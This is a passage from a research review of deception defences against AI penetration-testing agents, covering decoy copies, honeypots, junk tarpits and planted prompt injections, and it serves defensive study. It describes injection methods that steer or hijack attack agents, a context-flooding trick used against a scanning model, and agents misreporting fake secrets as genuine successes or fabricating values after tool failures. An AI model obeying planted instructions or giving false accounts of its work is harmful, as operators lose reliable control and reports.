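The result did not carry over to newer agents. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted these techniques into 13 planted items and tested them on 15 tasks from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of web applications with known real vulnerabilities. A program checks whether each attack succeeded. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, running in a later version of PentestGPT. Each model had three tries at each task, and at least one try succeeded in 29 of the 60 model-task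 pairs, both without any defence and with all 13 items in place.

Eight of the items led to no visible action, and the agents used one or two steps on each of the other five. They ignored claims that did not fit the attack they were pursuing and dropped other leads after a quick check. For example, one item was a claim that the machine had a user called "LLM" with a weak password. The agent looked at the list of users, found no such name, and moved on.

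Better models are probably a large part of the explanation, but the two trials also differed in other ways. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues chose their ten items from the combinations of technique and location that had worked best in earlier tests. The items in the newer trial were mostly comments in web pages, and the researchers were comparing them with their own system.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also tried warning the agent. When GPT-4o's instructions described the techniques, the share of planted items that worked fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of harmless items, which would make it useless as an attacker. In the Rouxii experiment, by contrast, knowing specific signs reduced false alarms.

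### Moving the attacker to a copy

Planted text works only if the agent falls for it. Roh and colleagues wanted a defence that would hold even against a working exploit, so they moved the attacker to a copy of the application. Their method has four steps:

1. Before any attack, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places where it expects attacks. A second agent uses the list to plan decoy pages, fake endpoints (addresses that accept requests), hints that lead to them, and honeytokens.
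2. During an attack, a fixed program called the router watches each client. Text that looks like an attack makes the client a suspect, and so do five "page not found" replies within 20 requests.
3. The router confirms the client as an attacker if it uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy, or sends attack text to one of the places on the list.
4. From then on, the router sends all the client's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret of its own. The client never gets back to the real one.

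Roh and colleagues tested this on the 40 critical tasks in CVE-Bench and on 20 new tasks with different applications. An attack counted as a success if it achieved any of eight results, such as reading a secret file or logging in as an administrator. The agents did not know which vulnerability each application had.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, with the defence | Exploit worked only on the copy |
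|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 (31 valid runs) | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The last column shows that the defence redirected attacks. ARTEX's exploits often worked, but on the copy instead of the real target. If the lures had only made the applications harder to exploit, the exploits would have failed on the copy too. Of the CVE-Bench tasks that ARTEX had solved without the defence, fifteen also had a valid run with it, and in ten of those its exploit worked on the copy. One run per task is too few to rule out that exploits worked somewhat less often than before.

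The fall in real compromises is much more certain. ARTEX had valid runs with the defence on 30 of the tasks it had solved without it, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate in those runs has an upper limit of only 11.6%. The unequal time limits can't explain the fall, because the attacker had 1,500 seconds with the defence and 1,200 without it, although delays of two to four seconds on deceptive replies used up some of the extra time. The extra time could have raised the number of exploits that worked on the copy.

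The result for Opus 4.8 is the least likely to carry over to other settings, because Opus 4.8 also planned the lures, with notes on how it had attacked these same tasks. The new tasks are a fairer test, but only ARTEX attempted them, running on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Routing was also unusually easy because all the attacker's requests arrived through an entrance that nobody else used, so the router never had to recognise a client that had changed its address. On the internet, an attacker who changed address would be treated as a new client, with access to the real application.

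### How much of the protection came from deception

The router usually acted early, confirming ARTEX on CVE-Bench after a median of six requests and 27 seconds. But lures triggered the confirmation in only 23 of the 51 valid runs across both sets of tasks. In the other 28, the router detected attack text at a place on the list, which an ordinary intrusion detector could also do. Roh and colleagues did not test blocking confirmed clients, so their results can't show that redirecting attackers protects an application better than blocking them.

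The list of expected attacks named the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. When the list missed it, the defence relied on ARTEX trying something else first. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests to an address that did not exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that already knows which flaw to exploit would not need to look around and might get through on its first request. Unit 42's DeepSeek agent worked much like this, checking servers for a vulnerable version and then running a public exploit.

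Ghifiardi compared deception with an ordinary repair. A small model had to export protected records from a server with a debugging page that leaked a real key. The agent had the page's location. It succeeded in all 20 sessions with the leak and in none of the 20 sessions after Ghifiardi repaired the server by removing the page. In another 20 sessions, the page contained a planted key instead of the real one. No export succeeded, and in 19 of these sessions the server cut off the agent after it used the planted key.

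In this test the planted key added detection but could not have added protection, because removing the page had already stopped every export. The comparison is most relevant to owners who know about a weakness and can fix it. Roh and colleagues designed their defence for owners who don't know about the weakness or can't patch it in time, and a comparison with blocking would be more useful to those owners.

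### Decoys that leave the real target open

Two other defences never block the agent's access to the real application, so they work only while the agent chooses the decoy instead. Their results differ widely.

AgentSnare, built by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, places a program in front of a web application. The program adds hints about a maintenance login that needs no password and leads to a fake machine. Whenever the agent opens a file that does not exist yet, a small language model generates one, usually with a lead to follow next. Another program records every made-up fact so that later replies stay consistent. The researchers trained the model on simulated attacks, at each step picking the output that best kept the simulated attacker exploring.

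With AgentSnare in place, the number of pairs in which an attack succeeded fell from 29 of 60 to zero. The real applications were as vulnerable as before, but the agents spent half their tool calls on the fake machine. When the same hints led to a Cowrie honeypot instead, attacks succeeded in 19 pairs. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of the 29 original successes, so most of the evidence comes from them. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 had few successes even without AgentSnare, so their drop to zero is much weaker evidence.

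Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, placed a decoy endpoint beside a real one that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a request. The decoy's replies become more promising as the agent persists, and eventually include a request for a secret key from the agent's own machine. The tests covered eight harnesses, each with two models and three runs per model. Agents succeeded in 46 of 48 attacks on the real endpoint without the decoy (95.8%) and 38 of 48 with it (79.2%).

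Six of the eight lost successes came from two harnesses, CAI and PentestAgent. The decoy made almost no difference to the other six harnesses, which together went from 35 successes in 36 attacks to 33.

Counting methods don't explain the gap between the two studies. AgentSnare counts a pair of harness and model as exploited if any of three tries succeeded. By that rule, AgentTrap's result would look even weaker, with the number of exploited pairs falling from 16 of 16 to 14.

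A more likely reason is that the real flaw in the AgentTrap study was very easy to exploit. An agent that has found a working attack, like Ghifiardi's agent with its leaked key, has little reason to explore a decoy. CVE-Bench is much harder, so an agent that has been searching for a while may readily try a login that needs no password.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 broke into 13 of the 15 applications when they were undefended and none when AgentSnare protected them. The size of the decoy probably matters too. AgentTrap offers one suspicious endpoint, while AgentSnare offers a whole machine that keeps producing new leads.

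The laboratory setting may also have helped AgentSnare. Its fake machine's address was `host.docker.internal`, a name associated with Docker, a common tool for running software in isolated containers. An agent could infer from this that it was in an exercise and that the open login was the intended route. A criminal's agent attacking a company's website might find the same login much stranger.

### False reports of success

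A stolen secret can prove that an attack worked if the operator can check it, but a written report cannot, as *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) points out. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) reports that attack agents often declare success too early even without decoys, and it describes a harness in which a separate agent checks such claims against logs. Decoys make the problem worse by giving an agent evidence for a false claim.

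In the AgentSnare trials, the agents submitted 724 claims that they had completed their task, and 648 of these claims (89.5%) rested on evidence from the fake machine. The other 76 were also wrong, because no attack on a real application succeeded. The claims came from 180 runs, an average of four per run, so they do not represent 724 separate deceptions. If agents stop looking for the real flaw once they think they have finished, false successes might also help explain why no real attack succeeded.

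Knowing the signs of a honeypot helped only to a limited extent. Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran Rouxii with GPT-5.4 against AgentSnare, which has no published signs. Rouxii based 77.6% of its claims on fake evidence, compared with 96.5% for PentestGPT with the same model. The researchers interpret the lower share as greater caution. But Rouxii made more claims in total, so more of them were based on fake evidence (236, compared with 166 for PentestGPT). Rouxii failed to break into any of the 15 real applications.

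Roh and colleagues provide more detail on what an agent writes about decoys. From each ARTEX run they extracted one value, the first that looked like a secret in its findings, report or command output. They did this for 120 tasks, half with the defence described above and half with an extended version in which a model added new lures during the attack. Of these, 110 had valid runs. The extracted value was a planted fake in 55 runs:

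- In 30 runs, ARTEX reported the fake as a genuine finding. In 20 of these the researchers confirmed no working exploit, so the false result came from a lure alone.
- In seven runs, ARTEX recorded the fake but expressed doubt about it.
- In the remaining 18 runs, the fake appeared only in the raw output of a command.

ARTEX's instructions told it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and to check them against how the application behaved. Sometimes it did this well. In one run, it noticed that a debugging page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed, and concluded that the page could not be trusted.

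When ARTEX doubted one item, it did not always doubt the items around it. In one of the five runs in which it named a decoy but reported another fake as genuine, it found an administrator's password and a secret key in the same file. The password failed at login, so ARTEX called it a decoy, but it still reported the key. A password is easy to test, and there may have been no equally simple test for the key. A careful human would probably have suspected the whole file. This looks like the gap between recognition and action in the questionnaires, but ARTEX suspected one item and was wrong about another, and Roh and colleagues did not establish which it encountered first.

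Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs against the two versions of the defence. It may be more careful than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it also had more help. Its instructions included debugging pages, backup files and leaked credentials as examples of suspicious shortcuts, and it was asked to list any decoys it noticed. It also had to submit one value as the secret, whereas ARTEX could mention anything it found.

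ARTEX could also mislead its operator in ways that the 30 false reports do not include. In 61 of the 120 tasks, its exploit worked on the copy of the application. A report of such an attack would be right about the vulnerability but wrong about whose data the agent had reached. Because the copy was exact, an operator who tried the same exploit from a new address might succeed against the real application.

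### When the target hides a real flaw

A target can also mislead an agent by making a successful attack look like a failure. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put a program between the agent and a deliberately vulnerable online shop. The program let every attack through but altered some of the replies. In one task, a successful SQL injection produced the message "Invalid email or password". Five models attempted each of three tasks 15 times with unaltered replies and 15 times with altered ones.

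In the SQL injection task, the altered replies led to a median of 14 extra actions, many of them repeats. None of the five models recovered enough evidence to support a report of the flaw. They could have obtained it by writing the same attack in a different character encoding, which the program did not alter.

The agents did much better in a task where the program removed a piece of evidence from a single login reply, and logging in again brought it back. They obtained the evidence in 45 of 75 runs and reported it correctly in 44 of those. Evidently, they can report a flaw accurately once they have seen proof of it. Their difficulty in the SQL injection task was finding another way to get the proof when the obvious one kept failing.

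These agents were looking for flaws to report, whereas a thief might tell from an attack's other effects that it had worked. The program also had to be set up to recognize particular requests, and an owner who knows that much about a flaw could usually fix it.

### Services that a language model imitates

A decoy also has to pass the agent's checks. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Honeyval*, using honeypots in which a language model writes every reply. Five models imitated 16 web services, including a shopping cart and a login system. Four agents attacked the services with goals such as deleting a database table. The agents could not succeed because there was no database. Their instructions said that a service might be a honeypot and allowed them to report this and leave.

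The agents sent the imitations an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for simpler honeypots that followed fixed rules. They identified the imitations as honeypots in 24% of attacks, and the simpler honeypots far more often. When they identified an imitation, they commonly cited replies that contradicted earlier ones or did not match the service's documentation. They also mentioned slow replies, as even the fastest of the five models typically took more than three seconds to answer.

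A test of AgentSnare against one attacking model provided further evidence that consistency matters. When a general-purpose model wrote the fake machine's replies without the program that keeps track of invented facts, the attacker broke into four of 15 real applications, compared with one when the program was added.

#### Telling a weak agent from a good decoy

An agent may stay for a long time and suspect nothing because the decoy is excellent or because the agent is a poor hacker. Vero and colleagues separate these explanations by giving the same agents, with the same instructions, real versions of the 16 services, some vulnerable and some secure. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke into 99% of the vulnerable services, so general incompetence doesn't explain its failure to spot most imitations. A simple agent with Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke into 59%, so its behaviour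 toward a decoy is weaker evidence of what a capable attacker would do.

Including real services also makes it possible to measure false alarms. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, called 33% of the imitations honeypots, but also 26% of the real services. If half of all services were decoys, it would be right about 56% of the time when it called one a honeypot (33 ÷ 59), barely better than chance. In a study that used only decoys, this agent would simply have appeared to detect a third of them.

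A second control task tests the honeypots by sending them ordinary requests with known correct answers. The honeypots passed between 71% and 98% of these tests, depending on the model behind them. When the researchers told the honeypots to try prompt injection on suspected AI attackers, the average pass rate fell from 84% to 62%, because the honeypots also put injections into their replies to harmless requests. The agents' detection rate doubled to 50%.

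Each of the four agents ran on one of two models, so the exact rates may not hold for other attackers. Still, most other decoy trials would benefit from the same controls. Roh and colleagues and the AgentSnare researchers measured how often their attackers succeeded without a defence, but not how often the agents mistook genuine services for decoys.

#### Long visits are not proof of belief

In the Honeyval trials, some of the longest visits were to the least convincing decoys. When the researchers told the honeypots to persuade attackers that the service could not be hacked, the average visit grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but the detection rate rose from 24% to 45%. In another version, the honeypot's model often received a request without the earlier conversation and was much less accurate. Gemini CLI sent this version 110 requests and identified it as a honeypot 66% of the time, compared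 with 83 requests and 38% for the standard version.

An agent may send more requests to find out why the replies make no sense. A honeypot's owner would see the same long session whether the agent believed the decoy was real or was testing it.

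## Laboratory attacks with junk and endless tasks

A long session is even harder to interpret when the decoy contains nothing of value. An agent that works through hundreds of worthless pages may think they are valuable, may be checking whether they are, or may have no rule for when to stop. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how often agents recognise junk and what they do next, but few experiments measure both. The evidence so far suggests that agents usually notice bad data when an error message comes with it, but often accept it when it looks normal. Sometimes they carry on even after recognising it.

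### What gives junk away

Some junk is much easier to expose than other junk, depending on what the agent has to do.

- Meaningless text gives itself away, so the agent only has to read it.
- Repetition shows up over time. Each page may look fine, and the agent has to remember the earlier ones.
- Inconsistency shows up when the agent compares two replies, or compares a reply with the software's documentation.
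- A plausible fabrication fits everything else the agent can see. Only a check outside the decoy can expose it, such as trying a stolen password on the real system.

The harness can make repetition harder to spot by summarising earlier pages, since the agent may then no longer detect that page 300 is the same as page 20.

No published recognition rates for attack agents appear to cover all four kinds. The closest figures come from the decoy trials already described. Agents detected the Honeyval imitations in 24% of attacks, often citing contradictory replies, whereas about 90% of the agents' claims of success in the AgentSnare trials resulted from its consistent fakes. This would fit with fabrications being harder to expose than contradictions, but the agents and tasks were different.

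There is even less evidence on meaningless text. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026) mentions a case with the roles reversed, where an attacker used junk against a defender's model. The attacker published a JavaScript package whose main file repeated the phrase "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times. This was meant to fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, so that a model scanning the package could not analyse the malicious script that followed.

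Recognising this text as junk, even immediately, would not help a model much, because the text could still fill its context window. A honeypot could flood an attack agent with junk in the same way, but attack harnesses generally truncate long output, so most of the junk would never reach the model.

### Faulty questions and older models

Older language models often failed to mention flaws that they could identify when asked. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected more than 15,000 flawed science questions from students and tested GPT-4 and three open models on 1,000 of them. In one question in the collection, a deck starts with 543 club cards, Jake has 561 of them and returns 111, and the model must work out how many the deck now has. GPT-4 answered 93. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem,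 GPT-4 replied that a standard deck has only 13 clubs.

The table shows how often each model recognised the flaw under three different prompts.

| Model | Asked only to answer | Also told to say if a flaw prevented an answer | Asked whether the question had a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
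| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The last column probably overstates the models' ability, because every question in the test was flawed and a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. The researchers had also removed blatant nonsense from the collection, so the results mostly cover contradictions, missing information and false premises.

Ahn and colleagues compared 646 pairs of answers in which GPT-4 found the flaw in a question only when asked. In about 35% of the pairs, it went straight to the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest.

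These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The difference between the columns still matters for honeypot research because it suggests how much an interview after an attack could overstate what the agent had noticed on its own.

### Tool output that is wrong but looks normal

An agent that receives junk from a honeypot is in much the same position as one with faulty tools. Researchers have studied faulty tools more directly, but in ordinary tasks rather than attacks.

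*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials with four kinds of fault. A tool could time out, disappear, change the name of one of its inputs, or return a corrupted value that still had the right format. Whether agents detected a fault depended on whether it produced an explicit error. The corrupted value is the fault most like a honeypot's fabricated record, because nothing in the reply marks it as wrong.

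Reasoning models, which are trained to write out long intermediate steps before they act, detected fewer faults than models from the same families without this training. They also took more actions but recovered no better overall. A honeypot's owner might therefore mistake a reasoning model's extra activity after a false reply for suspicion.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply declared the failure; when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state, cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten. An operator could easily add such a sentence, but it would help more with missing data than with a fake record that looks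 complete.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of cases and ended with a confident fabrication in 6–26% of runs with a fault. The fabrications began when an agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tools' output reduced the problem. This check would probably be less useful inside a honeypot, where the defender writes all the output, because the second model would be comparing the agent's work with fake data.

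These results also make false reports in decoy trials harder to interpret, because an agent may report a secret that it made up on its own. Researchers therefore need to match each reported secret to a planted one, as they did in the ARTEX trials, before they attribute the report to the decoy.

Recognition is hard to measure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two language models classified the agents' behaviour, and their agreement was only 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 when they only had to compare the agent's answer with the truth. A recognition rate based on one model's reading of another's reasoning could therefore change a good deal if a different model judged it.

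*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents with poisoned search results, meant to make them believe something false, and with structural traps, meant to keep them in endless loops. Over more than 11,000 runs, agents that resisted one kind of attack were often more vulnerable to the other.

### Nine techniques against seven models

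Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, ran the largest direct test of time-wasting on attack agents. *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 attacks by seven models on an imitation company in Amazon's cloud, AWS. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Cyber, GLM 5.3 and versions of Opus, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Each agent started with a login that had few permissions and had two hours. The researchers counted how many of nine objectives it reached, such as reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges.

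The baseline environment contained ordinary canaries. Tracebit then added nine techniques, first one at a time and then all together, and ran each model about ten times in each condition. One technique, staged encryption, gives the agent real encrypted material to crack. Another, a slow recovery service, makes it wait and retry. A third, a fake report from an earlier security test, describes real targets as canaries.

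| What the researchers measured | Baseline | With the techniques |
|---|---|---|
| All nine techniques, seven models: runs that reached an objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| The same, within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| The same, objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| All nine techniques, GPT-6 Astra: average length of a run | 9 minutes | 81 minutes |
| The same, average cost of the model | $5.55 | $21.77 |
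| Staged encryption only, GLM 5.3: runs that reached an objective | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The same, average time to the first objective | 4.0 minutes | 31.2 minutes |
| Fake report only, four models: runs that reached an objective | 39 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

#### Delay and cost

Staged encryption delayed GLM by about 27 minutes on average but never stopped it from reaching an objective. The delay is useful if someone is ready to respond. For example, a defender who needs 20 minutes to shut off a stolen login would usually be too late if the agent takes four minutes, but would have a reasonable chance if it takes 31.

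With all nine techniques in use, the runs of Astra, the strongest attacker, became about nine times as long, but it still reached an objective in eight of ten. The averages imply that the seven models together reached 16 objectives under these conditions, 11 of them by Astra. Some of Astra's 81 minutes were therefore productive, and some may have come after it had already reached an objective.

Tracebit also reports that the model cost per objective reached rose 23-fold, from $1.33 to $31.10, for the six models with complete records. This overstates the added expense to the attacker, because the cost of a run rose by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, and most of the increase came from agents reaching fewer objectives. Few serious criminals would give up over a $22 run, and those who run their agents on other people's model servers may pay nothing.

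#### The agent that read 825 pages

One run suggests that recognising a data source as endless may not make an agent stop. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reports that GLM recognised that a decoy data source was effectively endless, but the run still went through 825 pages made from the same six fragments. In another trap, GLM wrote that "the treadmill MUST end somewhere".

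An agent can reasonably keep reading for a while. If each page is a random draw and the agent has seen nothing new in n pages, the chance that the next page contains something new is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is 10% after 30 pages and 0.4% after 800. If a page costs a fraction of a cent and the agent might find a company's database, even a 0.4% chance could justify reading another page. But this reasoning assumes that the source might be real. Once the agent has concluded that somebody built the source to go on forever, it has almost nothing to gain from reading more.

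The number of pages may also exaggerate how often the model chose to continue, because an agent can fetch hundreds of pages with one short script. The case shows that an agent can recognise an endless source and still spend a lot of effort on it, but a single run isn't enough to tell how common this is.

#### The report that protected real targets

The fake report had the most striking effect of any single technique. Adding it alone to the baseline cut the number of runs in which Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective from 39 of 40 to two of 40. Some agents accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited.

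This seems to contradict the Honeyquest results, but here a mistake had consequences, because an intruder that touches a canary may lose its access. An agent that believed the report had good reason to stay away, but it was wrong to trust a document it had found on the target's own system. The result is good evidence that an agent's beliefs about decoys can change its behavior, at least when they come from an explicit warning.

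The same four models reached no objectives in 40 runs with all nine techniques in place. The report alone had cut the number of objectives reached to two, so the other eight may have added little protection against these models.

Astra, by contrast, reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. It may have distrusted the warnings and used the report to find targets, since the systems listed as canaries were in fact valuable. If so, a defender who plants such a report is relying on the attacker to believe it.

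#### How far to trust the result

Tracebit admits to being "naturally biased" about deception, and its page on the trial also advertises its products, but its method has some strengths. Alessandro Brucato explains in Tracebit's account of its test range that each run starts in a fresh environment, and that the comparison runs use the same model, prompt and time limit. The company also excluded runs that ended because the model refused, its provider blocked it or something broke, rather than counting them as successes for the defence.

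Brucato also describes problems the team had while building the range. Agents noticed that the AWS environment was fake, found access left behind by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed. Any agent that still suspects the environment is fake may behave differently from one attacking a real company.

Ten runs per model is also a small number. A model that reached no objective in ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. With all the techniques in place, Opus reached an objective in three of its ten runs. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, an operator who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success, though the canaries would also give the defender five chances to notice. Tracebit notes that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run attempts in parallel, and that more capable models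 have been harder to deceive.

The trial measured objectives, time, cost and contact with canaries, but not how often agents recognized each technique. A test by Booz Allen, a consulting firm that also sells deception against AI attackers, does not report this either. Its strongest set-up cut attackers' success by more than 95% within a two-hour limit. That set-up combined decoys with controls that respond to the attacker, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from fooling the agents.

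### Bait that agents pass over

An agent that leaves bait alone may not have recognised it as bait, or even paid attention to it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete, genuine solutions in the environments of agents doing ordinary tasks. In the command-line and programming tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder. In the AppWorld tasks, which involve simulated email, calendars and other apps, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

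The researchers ran three models ten times on each task. They recorded whether the solution, or the text announcing it, appeared in the agent's prompt, and whether any of the agent's commands referred to it.

| Tasks | Solution appeared in the prompt | Agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 53–98% of runs | 6–17% of runs |
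| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% of runs | At most 6.3% of runs |

The most extreme case was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. It received the help text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. Using the command could have raised its score considerably, since it solved only about 40% of these tasks without the solution.

When the solution appeared on Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b ignored it 54% of the time with reasoning set to high and 82% of the time with reasoning set to low. If the solution file had been a decoy, anyone who counts untouched bait as evidence of caution could have wrongly concluded that the model was more cautious at the low setting.

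The harness also affects how often agents use the solution. Agents restricted to a plain command line used it about twice as often as agents that also had a file editor. Two attackers with the same model but different tools could therefore touch a decoy at different rates, even if neither suspects a trap.

Engländer and colleagues attribute the neglect to a lack of "environmental curiosity". But an agent might instead avoid a file called `solution.sh` because using it looks like cheating. The researchers checked the agents' commands, so their rates don't distinguish agents that overlooked the solution from agents that decided against using it. However, agents used the solution more often when they reasoned for longer or were told to investigate every file they found, which fits inattention somewhat better than deliberate restraint.

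Agents ignore a free solution, yet attack agents readily take fake passwords. The researchers' explanation is that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect and rarely change plans when they find something unexpected. An attack agent expects to find passwords, so a planted one fits its plan. It might ignore a strange file with no obvious connection to the attack, however valuable the file looked.

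Researchers can test whether agents recognize decoys by also planting genuine items that resemble them. Agents that ignore 90% of the decoys but only half of the genuine items are probably telling the two apart, whereas ignoring half of each would be no evidence of recognition.

### Decoy pages for web crawlers

According to Digiday's *WTF is LLM honeypotting?*, a small number of publishers and online shops are trying out endless junk against crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk for AI companies and others. One method sends a crawler into a maze of generated pages that look plausible but are gibberish. The site's owner hopes to make crawling more expensive and to degrade any model trained on the text.

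A simple crawler collects pages without checking their content, so the number of junk pages it downloads doesn't show whether a language model would recognise them as junk. The junk can be recognised only later, when the crawler's owner filters the collected text or a model reads it. An attack agent could recognise junk during the attack, because each reply is in its prompt when it chooses its next step.

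It is also unclear how well the mazes work. Frederick Jahn, co-founder of Centennal, told Digiday that they are easy to spot and that stealthy crawlers often never see them, because the site fails to identify those crawlers as bots. Simon Wistow, co-founder of Fastly, a company that delivers web pages for other businesses, is more optimistic about making large-scale scraping unprofitable. But he warns that a crawler could still be in the maze five days later, after 20 million pages, or about 46 a second, all of which the site's owner pays to serve.

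## Laboratory attacks with hostile instructions and files

Junk can waste an attack agent's time and money, while hostile material can also make the agent stop, follow the defender's instructions or expose its operator's machine. In 2024, a sentence or two of planted text was often enough to do this. Newer agents usually recognise such text, and researchers have had more success with text that triggers a model's own refusals and with files that run the defender's code when an agent opens them.

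### Planted instructions in 2024

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a defence that runs decoys beside the real services on a machine. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins, and another is a login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Mantis sends a prompt injection only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, which shows that the visitor is attacking. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once their attack seemed to be going well. A message that fitted the agent's own goal worked better than an order to ignore previous instructions. Mantis formats the message so that a person looking at a screen won't see it but the model still receives it in full.

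The defender chooses between two aims. In a "counterstrike", the injection gets the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. In a "tarpit", the injection leads the agent into a fake file system with endless folders.

The researchers tested three attack harnesses, most of them with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines. They picked very easy machines because decoys have little chance to work when an agent can break in within a few steps. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 attempts. With it, they succeeded in 11 of 450, and Mantis had its intended effect about 95% of the time.

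When Mantis failed, it was usually because the agent never received the injection. For example, an agent would make mistakes in its attack on the decoy login page, give up and move on to the real service. The 2024 models seem to have followed the injected instruction nearly every time they received it.

The agents were just as bad at leaving the tarpit. None turned back, even when a single folder appeared to contain thousands of others, which would make almost any person suspicious. The researchers ended each attack after 30 rounds at most, so they didn't see whether an agent would eventually have given up. The attacker's cost depended on the harness. One that put its most recent results back into every prompt became expensive to run, while another that cut off long output stayed cheap.

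In *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Heckel (2024) put the planted text where an agent would meet it even earlier, in the version banner of an SSH server. The text therefore appeared in the results when the agent scanned the network. The server was a honeypot that nobody could log in to, placed next to a vulnerable machine it was meant to protect. Heckel tried three texts on GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3 405B and Mistral Large 2. He tested each text on each model three times without a warning and three times with instructions warning that scan results might contain an injection.

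| Planted text | Worked on agents without a warning | Worked on agents with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal to stop the attack | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| A direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| An offer of a fake exploit to download | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Llama accounts for the half point. It tended to inspect the fake exploit after downloading it, and then ran out of steps before executing it.

After the warning, GPT-4o resisted the direct command in all three attempts but still downloaded and ran the fake exploit every time. With so few attempts, three out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Still, the difference makes sense, because a command addressed to the model looks like an injection, while an exploit is what an attack agent is looking for. Heckel compares the agents to unskilled human hackers, who also tend to run code from strangers.

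### Newer agents recognise the instruction

By November 2026, agents could spot a planted instruction much more easily. In an appendix to *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues tested one on Claude Opus 5 and two versions each of GLM and DeepSeek. The agents had to break into a decoy MCP server. The server's instructions and its tool description contained a message, supposedly from the agent's user, that asked the agent to report its model and harness to an address on the server before continuing. In half of the 30 runs, the message also addressed the agent as Mixtral, a different language model.

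The agents sent 27 messages to the address, but none contained the name of the agent's own model. Some were empty, some gave a placeholder such as "test-model", and some repeated the name Mixtral. (A version of the decoy that demanded the model's name as a condition of access, without any injection, obtained the right name in 14 of 15 runs.)

The researchers also read the agents' reasoning and interviewed them afterwards. They first had to set aside the runs in which an agent had discovered the name of the decoy's container, because the name included the word "trap". That left 21 runs with an injection:

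- In all 21, the agent called the message a prompt injection while it was still attacking.
- In 12, it went on to call the machine a honeypot or a trap because of the message.
- In 16, it said in the interview that the machine was a decoy or that it was unsure, and cited the message.

The 12 are better evidence of suspicion than the 16, because the interviewer asked directly about honeypots. They also show that an agent can recognise an injection without recognising a honeypot. In the other nine runs, the agent identified the message correctly but did not conclude during the attack that the whole machine was fake. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone else could plant an injection on a real server.

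The agents kept attacking even after they had called the machine a trap. They had little reason to stop, because touching a decoy had no penalty. But they did tell their operator about the trap. One agent warned at the end of its report that the address was there to collect the fingerprints of AI agents. This is awkward for the honeypot's owner, whose log shows an attack continuing as normal while the agent's operator learns that the server is a decoy.

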